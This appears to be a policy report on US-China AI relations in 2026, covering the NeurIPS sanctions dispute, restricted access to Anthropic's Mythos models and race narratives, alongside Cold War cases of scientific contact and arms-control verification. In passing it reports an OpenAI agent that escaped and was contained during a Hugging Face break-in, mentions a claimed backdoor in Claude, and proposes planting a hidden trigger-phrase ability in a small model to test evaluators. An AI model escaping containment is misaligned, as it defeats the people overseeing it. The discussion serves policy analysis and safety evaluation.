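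Chinese scientific societies reacted within two days. In a March 25 statement, reproduced in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (詹, 2026), the China Computer Federation accused NeurIPS of politicizing academic exchange and asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it. If the organizers did not correct the rule, the federation threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, which Chinese universities use in promotion decisions. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day and announced plans to remove the conference from its own list, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*.

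The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for scientists and engineers, used the harshest language. It accused the NeurIPS organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026). On March 27, CAST stopped funding trips to NeurIPS and ruled that papers accepted there in 2026 would not count as major achievements in applications for its projects (China Association for Science and Technology, *Statement*, 2026).

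The organizers apologized the same day. NeurIPS (2026) said that it had never intended to go beyond what the law required, and blamed miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. The new text, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only SDNs and people or institutions affiliated with them. It also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. The foundation's explanation is believable, because if it could make this mistake even in a correction, it could easily have linked to the wrong list by accident.

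Scientists outside China also believed what the handbook said. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive". They could easily have asked a colleague in California, but they read the rule much as the federation in Beijing did. The false belief came from a badly prepared document and had little to do with distance between the two communities. NASA officials made a similar mistake in 2013, when they read a funding law too broadly and barred Chinese scientists from a conference on the Kepler space telescope.

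News coverage also got some details wrong. A timeline that Caixin Global labels as AI-generated, published with its article *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), puts Huawei, SenseTime and three other companies on the SDN list, but they are on the investment list. If they were on the SDN list, the corrected rule would still exclude them and the reversal would have meant very little.

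The foundation and its lawyers could have avoided the mistake by consulting the conference's organizing committee. Its members include people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, any of whom would probably have seen what the link implied. Although the two communities were in contact, the foundation and its lawyers apparently didn't consult the committee, which wrote that it was "particularly saddened to learn" of the error.

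More contact afterwards would have helped less. Global Times promptly reported the apology, yet The Wire China found that CAST kept its penalties in place. By then the organizers had cleared up the misunderstanding, but distrust and a conflict of interests remained. Ren Mengye, a New York University computer scientist who had handled communications for the 2025 conference, said that even organizations are "at the mercy of international politics and governments". The rule had changed twice in four days, so a Chinese scientist could reasonably agree with him.

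CAST also had something to gain, because it wants strong conferences in China regardless of what the lawyers in California meant. Within about two weeks, it and other national bodies had asked the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS committee, wrote on social media that Chinese researchers can't always tie their fate to rules that others make.

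The complaint was only partly based on an error. The corrected rule still excludes Chinese entities on the SDN list, which number 873 by Global Times' count. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, asked whether NeurIPS had ever sought an exemption for sanctioned institutions. One precedent is from 2004, when OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, including Iran and Cuba.

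### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

NeurIPS opens in Sydney on December 6, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris. No count of Chinese papers appears to be public yet, but the 2025 conference provides a good baseline. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China traced 10,280 authors of papers at that conference. About 4,100 (40 percent) went on to work in China and about 3,500 (34 percent) in the United States. A successful boycott would sharply reduce the Chinese share.

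Evidence so far suggests that the boycott was far from complete. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on December 8. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), Liu will be the first scholar from a university or institute in mainland China to give an invited talk at the main venue. The same evening, the academy and a Shanghai investment fund are hosting a dinner nearby to recruit young AI researchers. The Ministry of Education and the city of Beijing jointly set up the academy, according to 新浪科技's *NeurIPS 2026悉尼见！与有趣的头脑，共赴一场灵感之约* (2026). A state-founded academy is therefore recruiting at a conference that another Chinese state body has stopped funding scientists to attend.

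Submissions to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in Bremen, Germany, in August, may be a better guide to the choices of thousands of researchers than one speaker and a dinner. The China Computer Federation had lowered the conference's rating from A to B some months before, but Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026) concludes that people may overestimate the federation's influence. That could be right, but a lower rating is much milder than a call for a boycott, and the site gives no figure for the previous year.

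The Bremen conference also shows that factors unrelated to US or Chinese science policy can reduce contact. China had the most registered participants, 669, but the reporter saw far fewer in the halls. Bo An, a vice-chair of the program committee, blamed much of the gap on strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou. A count of papers would not show these absences, because papers still appeared when their authors could not attend.

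CAST's penalties were narrower than the headlines suggested. They apply only to CAST's funding and projects, and CAST still recognizes the academic influence of a NeurIPS paper if a Chinese scientific society evaluates it. Most universities could still count such papers. If many authors avoided NeurIPS anyway, fear of looking disloyal, which one Chinese scientist described to The Wire China in the spring, probably mattered more than the written rule.

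### Who may use Mythos

The dispute over Anthropic's models began on April 7, 2026, when the company announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which helps selected organizations protect their systems against the attacks such a model makes possible. The project grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Dario Amodei also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

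On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public entirely. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

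The reported reason was a hacking incident linked to China. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says that the administration pressed Anthropic to disable the models worldwide, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander describe an order about foreigners and say that Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable. Both accounts could be true, because a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to shut out everyone to obey an order that covers only some of them. Under the deemed-export rule, even a Chinese citizen in California can count as foreign.

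An analyst in Beijing might have seen the June order as a move against China, which would be partly right given the reported trigger. But British and Japanese users lost access too, and the later decision to release Fable 5 again is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep every strong American model in the United States. Without public details of the hacking incident, nobody outside the two governments can judge whether the order was a sensible response or an overreaction.

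The exclusion from Glasswing is harder to explain away. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies have security flaws too, and a model that can find them exists in a country whose government calls China an adversary. China's minister of state security is right to worry about this, even if no American intends an attack.

Anthropic and the US government also had good reasons to refuse, since such a model is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic could not have checked whether the security services had asked a Chinese think tank to apply, or what the think tank did with the results. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they want to keep the subject out of the official talks. They quote the consultant Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States.

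The two countries' interests partly overlap. Suppose Mythos could find 1,000 serious flaws, of which 700 are in software that both countries use, 200 in software used only in the United States and 100 in software used only in China. When an American company repairs the 700, Chinese users who install the updates also become safer. The countries' interests conflict over the last 100, because reporting them to Beijing would protect Chinese hospitals but might also deprive American intelligence agencies of a way into Chinese systems. An agreement to report flaws in hospital and power grid software would cover some of those 100 without giving anyone in China access to the model.

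Better contact would therefore have changed this episode very little. The think tank's request was a form of contact, and Anthropic answered it clearly. The quarrel was mostly a conflict of interests, made worse by distrust for which both governments are partly responsible. MacCarthy and Schonander also call the April announcement the turning point in efforts to restart official talks on AI risk, which someone worried about lost contact would not expect. News of a dangerous new ability made both governments more willing to meet, even though it gave them another reason to distrust each other.

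A related episode on the Chinese side is closer to a misunderstanding. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. The term is ambiguous, because a backdoor is normally a hidden way in left on purpose, while a vulnerability is usually a mistake. Engineers from the two sides could probably settle which it was by looking at the code together. Without such a meeting, a Chinese manager will assume espionage, and an American may assume that the Chinese agency invented the charge in retaliation.

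### The race to superintelligence

People use the term "AI race" to mean several things. Companies in both countries compete for customers and engineers, and both governments want their own companies to lead. Some Americans also believe that the Chinese government is making an all-out effort to build superintelligence first, at almost any risk. The evidence of competition is overwhelming, but it does little to show whether such an effort exists.

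News reports help to blur the difference between competing to develop advanced models and sprinting toward superintelligence. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026), a Reuters story, describes China as "locked in an intensifying race with the United States" to develop the most advanced models. The Washington Examiner uses similar words in an article about the two governments' plans to discuss safety. Readers who already believe that China is sprinting toward superintelligence will take such stories as confirmation, though neither outlet makes that claim.

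American official documents are more explicit. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and wrote in its opening lines that the United States was competing for global dominance. A Chinese reader would be right to conclude from this that Washington wants to win.

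Chinese government documents also set ambitious goals for AI, but the goals are not clearly about AGI. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. The closest to an official call for AGI came in April 2023, when the Politburo said that the country should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a category that includes today's chatbots. Readers who see it translated as "AGI" could mistake a routine policy statement for evidence that China is racing to build AGI.

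Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the idea of a race to superintelligence came mainly from the United States and that there was little evidence of the Chinese government taking part in one. He warned that Americans who believed in the race could drop precautions and tighten restrictions on China, and so bring about the race they feared, in the kind of spiral Jervis described.

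Events since then have weakened part of this case, and it is no longer plausible that only Americans aim for AGI. Xiao notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of the Chinese company Z.ai have both recently discussed AGI in public. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had already named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley because the model came so close to the best American ones.

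The best argument for the American view is that China's calm may reflect a shortage of chips more than a considered choice. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips for the largest training runs, and a government that expected to lose a race would have good reason to talk about useful applications and caution instead. Top AI staff reportedly need permission to travel, and some companies have decided to stop publishing their best models. Both are at least consistent with a government that has begun to treat AI as a strategic weapon.

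They are also consistent with ordinary fear of theft, and an all-out race should produce other signs. The government would probably gather scarce chips in one or two laboratories instead of letting a dozen companies compete for them. It would have little patience with security assessments before launch. It would not want companies to publish the weights of strong models, because rivals could then use them. Much of what China does looks more like industrial policy than an all-out race, though the evidence from open models is weaker than it was a year ago. A reasonable reader might put the chance that Beijing is already racing all-out for superintelligence well below half, but not close to zero.

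The belief that China doesn't care about safety is much easier to refute. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping devoted one of the four main parts of the opening speech to safety, and called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. A leader may not mean such things, but an indifferent government would not spend time and money on the standards committee's detailed work on deception and escape, or on the dangerous-capability tests at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese companies have a much weaker record, and an American could justifiably say that many of them test or publish too little.

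Xiao also mentions that the people who contained the escaped OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face break-in reportedly had help from an open model made by Z.ai, a Chinese company. That detail fits neither country's picture of the other. Many Americans consider OpenAI a leader in safety and consider China reckless.

Chinese beliefs about the United States also mix truth and error. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism" after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies for copying American models. In Washington, some people saw a new international AI organization in Shanghai as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains. Each side may have been right about the other's motives in these cases. Xiao, who has spent years in talks with Americans, reads their policy more carefully, and recognizes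 from the June 2026 order and a presidential memorandum of the same month that Washington takes AI security seriously, though as a matter of national security. This reading is accurate, but a Chinese reader who knew only the title *Winning the Race* would probably not reach it.

Xiao also criticizes Beijing for failing to say publicly what it wants from the new official dialogue, which leaves Americans guessing. The Chinese government could correct some of these guesses by publishing an agenda, without any new contact between scientists. It has a motive not to, since stating its aims early would weaken its bargaining position.

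Conversations between researchers would help with some parts of this dispute more than others. An engineer at DeepSeek can explain how the company tests a model and whether its staff think of AGI as a product or a weapon. But the engineer probably doesn't know what the Politburo would do with ten times as many chips, and may not be free to speculate about it with an American.

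## Cold War arms control: when scientists' contact corrected errors and when it did not

Most Soviet scientists during the Cold War were in much the same position as a DeepSeek engineer who can't predict what the Politburo would do. For that period, though, historians can check what each side believed against archives and the memories of people who were there. Meetings between scientists did little to correct several of the most dangerous errors, partly because governments had deliberately encouraged some of those errors. The meetings helped more with technical disputes that measurements could settle.

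### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA, shows how little evidence there was for it. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper presented his claim as fact that June. Analysts also saw that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, and assumed that a large force would follow.

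Other evidence suggested that the Soviet missile force was small. The CIA's Roland Inlow calculated from American experience that a large force might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but analysts could find almost no trace of such an effort. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the rest, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviets had built very few. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents in that year's main estimate suited the services' short-term interests.

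The agencies' estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had in mid-1961, or in September for the last row, fell quickly:

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 |

Later analysis put the true number of Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 at four. The Soviets had decided to deploy very few of their first model, which was large and hard to handle, and to wait for a better one.

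Satellites did most to correct the error. They returned their first usable photographs in August 1960, and by the following summer they had shown how few launch sites there were. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, called the gap a hoax in spring 1961, but his word alone would not have been enough to correct the error. Even the photographs did not convince the Air Force, which could point out that little more than half of the most likely areas had been covered. The photographs also confirmed a real danger. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the text of the September estimate, the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

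American and Soviet scientists had been meeting privately at the Pugwash conferences since July 1957. More of these meetings would probably not have corrected the American belief in a missile gap. Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in it, and a Soviet physicist who revealed the true number of missiles would have been committing treason, the crime for which the Soviet government executed Penkovsky in 1963.

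### Soviet disbelief about biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program. The army destroyed its stocks while reporters watched. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team in August 1972 through some of the former weapons buildings, which the United States was turning into cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

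By then the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a much larger program of its own. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but it went ahead with the program anyway. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still making biological weapons. They never offered any evidence, according to CISSM (2013), a presentation from the University of Maryland's security studies center. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials knew the truth. If so, many Soviet scientists were sincerely mistaken because some of their officials were lying to them.

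Open publications may have made the misunderstanding worse. In 1970 a US Army journal published a speculative article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers took it as a sign of official policy, because a similar article in a Soviet journal would have reflected official policy. A reader in Beijing could make the same mistake about an American officer's speculative essay on AI warfare.

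The United States also deceived the Soviets directly, using double agents until mid-1971 to suggest that it had kept a secret biological weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who wrote the fullest history of the Soviet program, call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. CISSM gives reason to doubt that the deception had much effect, since the available Politburo documents never mention the false information and none of the former insiders whom historians interviewed had heard of it.

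Better information might not have stopped the Soviet program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for genetics and knew that the leadership paid for weapons more readily than for medicine. The military wanted to match any new American technology. CISSM adds that some Soviet officials may have seen the end of the American program as a chance to get ahead. If so, the deterrence model fits better than the spiral model, and convincing Moscow that the Americans had stopped could have made the Soviet program more attractive.

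### The disputed danger of Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were very tense. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Many historians have since written that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

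Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes this using archives from the former Soviet bloc. Earlier accounts had blamed RYaN, a Soviet project to detect signs of a surprise attack. Miles found that RYaN was still in development in 1983 and that its designers did not settle on their 292 warning signs until 1986. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and told their superiors that it didn't reflect how NATO saw the international situation. The Politburo discussed only domestic issues at its first meeting after the exercise.

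The National Security Archive (2025), a private research group in Washington, has published evidence that the danger was real. In 1989 Leonard Perroots, an American general, reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert during the exercise and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. A presidential advisory board investigated, drawing on more than 75 interviews, and concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The State Department has since deleted Perroots's report from its official history of the period.

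The two accounts are largely compatible. Miles's evidence is strongest on the leaders in Moscow and the Archive's on forces in the field, and an air army can go on alert without the Politburo planning a war. Soviet leaders probably never came close to ordering a first strike. But an American alert in response, which Perroots avoided, could have led both sides to keep raising their readiness.

Espionage provided some of the most reassuring information. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war, and Soviet officers were listening to the communications system NATO would have used to release its nuclear weapons. Americans understood Soviet fears less well. The advisory board criticized US intelligence for assuming that Soviet leaders must know the United States would never start a war.

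### Missile defense and the 1972 treaty

Scientists seem to have had more influence on missile defense. In the early 1960s many Soviet experts saw nothing wrong with a system that could only shoot down incoming warheads. American physicists explained at Pugwash meetings why it could still make an arms race worse. Suppose a country believes it must be able to land 100 warheads on its rival to deter an attack. If the rival builds a defense that might stop half of them, a cautious planner has to assume that it will, so the country needs 200. If both countries do this, they have twice as many warheads and are no safer.

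The Soviet government was slow to accept the argument. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara urged limits on missile defenses at a summit in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin objected angrily. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites, with no more than 100 interceptors per site.

*Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's 1999 history of unofficial contacts between the two sides, gives the scientists' meetings part of the credit. Few people could reach the top Soviet leaders, but someone who did could have a large effect because those leaders could impose a decision. In the United States, getting a hearing was much easier, but changing policy was much harder. If this is right, a Chinese scientist with access to the Politburo may be a more useful contact than a dozen without it.

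Moscow had other reasons to change its mind. Its own defense system was working badly. Moscow announced that it was ready for talks in June 1968, three days after the US Senate voted to fund an American system, so it may have been trying to stop a competition it expected to lose. The physicist Andrei Sakharov also urged the leadership to accept limits in 1967, although his secret work kept him away from Pugwash, so Soviet scientists could evidently work out the logic for themselves.

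The treaty also depended on satellites, which each country could use to watch for the large radars and launchers that a missile defense needs. Without satellites, neither would have had much reason to trust the other's promise. The scientists probably helped the Soviet leadership see why a limit might be in its interest, but they could not have given it a way to check that the Americans were complying.

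### Measuring nuclear explosions

In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists went further and took measurements in each other's countries. The issue was the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union was probably breaking a 1974 treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT).

American seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet test from the strength of the waves it sent through the Earth. But hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs some of these waves, while the colder, harder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada. With rounded numbers, the formulas for the two sites are:

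Nevada: magnitude = 4.0 + 0.8 × log₁₀(kilotons)

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.4 + 0.8 × log₁₀(kilotons)

A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An American who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would estimate the yield at about 470 kilotons and accuse the Soviets of a flagrant violation. American experts knew the formula needed a correction but disagreed about how large it should be.

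In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up monitoring stations near each country's nuclear test sites. By July American seismologists were running instruments in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear testing, so the instruments recorded earthquakes and background noise. The seismologists found that the ground was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, so nearby stations could detect very small explosions. In 1987 they recorded chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons, thousands of times smaller than the treaty's limit.

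The project disproved the common American belief that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its test site, but it couldn't show whether past Soviet tests had broken the limit. When the Soviets resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, they made the Americans switch off their instruments during each test.

The two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment themselves in 1988. Each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured it, in Nevada on August 17 and in Kazakhstan on September 14. The measurement worked as follows:

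1. Engineers drilled one hole for the nuclear device and another several meters away for a long electrical cable.
2. When the device exploded, its shock wave spread through the rock and crushed more and more of the cable.
3. An instrument on the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable and timed their return, which showed how much of it was left at each moment.
4. From the speed at which the cable grew shorter, the scientists calculated the speed of the shock wave and so the force of the explosion.
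5. Distant seismic stations recorded the same explosion, so seismologists could compare its magnitude with a yield they had measured independently.

This last comparison helped settle how large the correction should be. The experiment also showed that each country could tolerate the other's scientists at one of its most secret sites. In 1990 the governments agreed on detailed rules for verifying the 1974 treaty, and the treaty came into force that December.

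Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded in spring 1988, before the experiment, that the seismic evidence was consistent with the Soviets keeping to the limit. Some American officials had also been in no hurry to resolve doubts about Soviet compliance, because those doubts gave them a reason to oppose a complete ban on tests.

Evangelista argues that the NRDC project mattered beyond seismology because Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who arranged it on the Soviet side, had influence with Mikhail Gorbachev and helped to make foreign inspection acceptable. *The End of the Cold War* (Abrams 2001), a review of Evangelista's book, presents it as a corrective to the idea that Ronald Reagan's hard line brought down the Soviet empire. Abrams, who had helped to found an international doctors' group that campaigned against nuclear weapons, was not a neutral reviewer.

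The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth instead explain Gorbachev's retreat mainly by Soviet economic decline. A poor economy gave Gorbachev a reason to want cheaper security, but it didn't require the Soviet Union to let American seismologists into Kazakhstan. The scientists' influence is easier to see in specific decisions like that one than in the end of the Cold War as a whole.

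### Talks inside a secret weapons program

A few months after the Americans set up their instruments in Kazakhstan, another group of American scientists went to Moscow to discuss biological weapons. They met on October 8 and 9 at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry (National Academy of Sciences, 1986). Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who had promoted the secret weapons program, directed the institute. Zilinskas quotes a later director as saying the institute was one of five Academy institutes chosen to carry out the program's secret decrees.

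Joshua Lederberg, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist who led the American delegation, wrote down his first impressions a few days later. He thought that all but one of the Soviet scientists had little background in biological weapons (Lederberg, 1986). The exception, a man named Ustinov, said that he and a colleague had briefed the others about a week earlier.

The records don't show which of the Soviet participants knew about the program, and many may have been sincere. Secrecy was strict even inside the weapons laboratories. At Vector, a Siberian virus research institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know that its work was for offensive weapons, according to CISSM. Some of the others heard that it was defensive. An American could have befriended a Vector scientist, received honest answers for years, and still been wrong about the purpose of the work.

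Soviet officials also used scientific meetings to spread a false story. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a military laboratory. In April 1988 three Soviet health officials came to the National Academy of Sciences in Washington to explain the outbreak. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988) lists further meetings planned at Johns Hopkins and Harvard. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who hosted the officials, found the meat story plausible at the time.

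Meselson later led the research that disproved it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team of Russian and American scientists compared the victims' locations with weather records. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that they identified the day the spores escaped and traced them to a military laboratory upwind. One of the researchers was a Russian doctor who had treated the victims and had met Meselson in Moscow in 1986. The early contacts that had spread the lie also helped to expose it once the scientists could visit the city.

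The Academy groups met again in Washington in May 1988 and in the Soviet Union in October 1989, while the program continued. CISSM reports that by November 1986, a month after the Moscow talks, the Politburo was discussing how to destroy the weapons. But it was doing so because a planned chemical weapons treaty might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The military then delayed the destruction, and research on more advanced weapons went on.

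The program was finally exposed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main institutes, defected. When Britain and the United States confronted Moscow the next year, Soviet officials lied within their own government too. CISSM recounts that Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program, brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply denying everything. Deputy Minister Victor Karpov told him he knew "none of what is written here is true". *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up. American diplomats who asked the Foreign Ministry about the program could not count on it to know the full story.

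### American and Chinese nuclear scientists

American and Chinese scientists have also had such contact. From the mid-1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Chinese ones on guarding and tracking nuclear material and on verifying arms control agreements. In Beijing in 1998, they demonstrated a joint system for protecting nuclear material. American visitors learned a good deal too. Danny Stillman, an intelligence official at the Los Alamos laboratory, toured Chinese weapons facilities that few foreigners had seen.

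The exchange ended after the Cox Report of 1999, in which a House of Representatives committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The committee also warned that scientific visits gave Chinese intelligence a chance to gather secrets. A group of scholars at Stanford replied that much of the report was inflammatory and that the evidence did not support some of its claims. China probably did obtain some secret information, though experts still dispute how much it helped. Ending work on locks and inventories was a poor way to protect warhead designs, but officials had good reason to worry about what weapons scientists might reveal in conversation.

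Contact later resumed in safer forms. In 2008 the National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control experts published an English–Chinese nuclear glossary of about 1,000 terms. It addressed misunderstandings that translation can cause. The usual Chinese word for "deterrence", *weishe*, for example, can also suggest coercion, so a Chinese reader may see a threat in an American statement that was meant to be defensive.

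Americans could not learn from the glossary what China planned to build. In 2021 independent American analysts used commercial satellite images to find more than 200 new missile silos under construction in China's western deserts. As in 1961, photographs revealed what years of conversation had not. But the images couldn't show why China was building the silos or how many would hold missiles, and talks might have helped answer those questions.

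### How far the comparison with AI holds

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for rivals working together on AI safety. They also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its nuclear locks, which prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be among the best subjects for cooperation on AI.

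The CIA spent years guessing about missiles it had never seen. Anyone can test an open AI model, so mistaken guesses about one should last weeks rather than years, at least among experts who look at the results. Errors about models that companies keep to themselves could last much longer.

Satellites are less helpful with AI. Their images can reveal a large data center and give some idea of its power use, but can't show whether the chips inside are running a shopping service or training a cyberweapon. A missile silo takes months to build and stays where it is, while someone can copy a model's weights in minutes. AI is closer to biological weapons, which the Soviets developed in ordinary-looking institutes that also did civilian work. This is discouraging, because scientific contact failed most badly with the biological program.

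The Soviet program belonged to a secretive state, however, while most AI developers are private companies. Their engineers change jobs, publish papers and sometimes complain in public, so a large deception would be harder to maintain, particularly in the United States. Companies can also act without waiting for a treaty, as the NRDC did. An American company could invite Chinese scientists to watch a safety test if export controls allowed it. But neither government could offer the other access to a company's models as easily as Moscow opened its own test site.

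The famous successes also give too favorable a picture of unofficial talks, because people remember the ideas that governments adopted. Suppose scientists made 50 proposals at such meetings, and governments would have adopted one in ten of them anyway. A historian could then write about five successes even if the meetings had no effect. A fair test would record every proposal when scientists made it, then compare how often governments adopted these proposals with how often they adopted similar ideas that never came up at a meeting. Evangelista's cases are better evidence than a list of successes because they trace how an idea reached a leader, but they can't show how often this happens.

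AI testers also have no equivalent of the cable in Kazakhstan, which measured the explosion without relying on seismology and so let both countries check their formulas. When two teams disagree about whether a model can help to build a weapon, they usually have no independent answer to compare with their scores. They could create a test with a known answer by training a small model to have a harmless hidden ability, such as solving a certain kind of puzzle only when a request contains a secret phrase. American and Chinese testers would each try to find the ability, and the people who built the model would know whether each team was right.

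Such an exercise would show how well each side's tests work without exposing a valuable model or a dangerous method. It would have to move faster than the joint nuclear experiment, which took nine months from the American and Soviet governments' agreement to plan it in December 1987 to its completion the following September. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 trails the leading American models by less than that.

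## Earlier cut-offs of technology and science

The joint nuclear tests of 1988 showed how much two rivals could learn by letting each other's scientists in. Governments have also tried to keep rivals' scientists and technology apart, and researchers have studied the results, mostly by counting machines, papers and citations. Few checked whether people on each side later misjudged the other.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

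From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to limit what their companies could sell to communist countries. CoCom was an informal body based in Paris and was not established by treaty. Its members, which included Japan and most of NATO, agreed on lists of restricted goods, including advanced computers, and any member could veto an exception.

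Soviet engineers designed good computers of their own in the 1950s and 1960s, but late in the 1960s their government decided that the bloc's main family of machines would copy IBM's System/360. Copying gave Soviet users a huge library of existing software but kept them behind. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its successor.

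It is hard to say how much of this lag the embargo caused. The embargo kept the Soviet Union from openly buying the best computers and much of the equipment for making chips, but Soviet factories had little reason to improve because their customers couldn't go elsewhere. Soviet agents also obtained much Western technology through theft and front companies.

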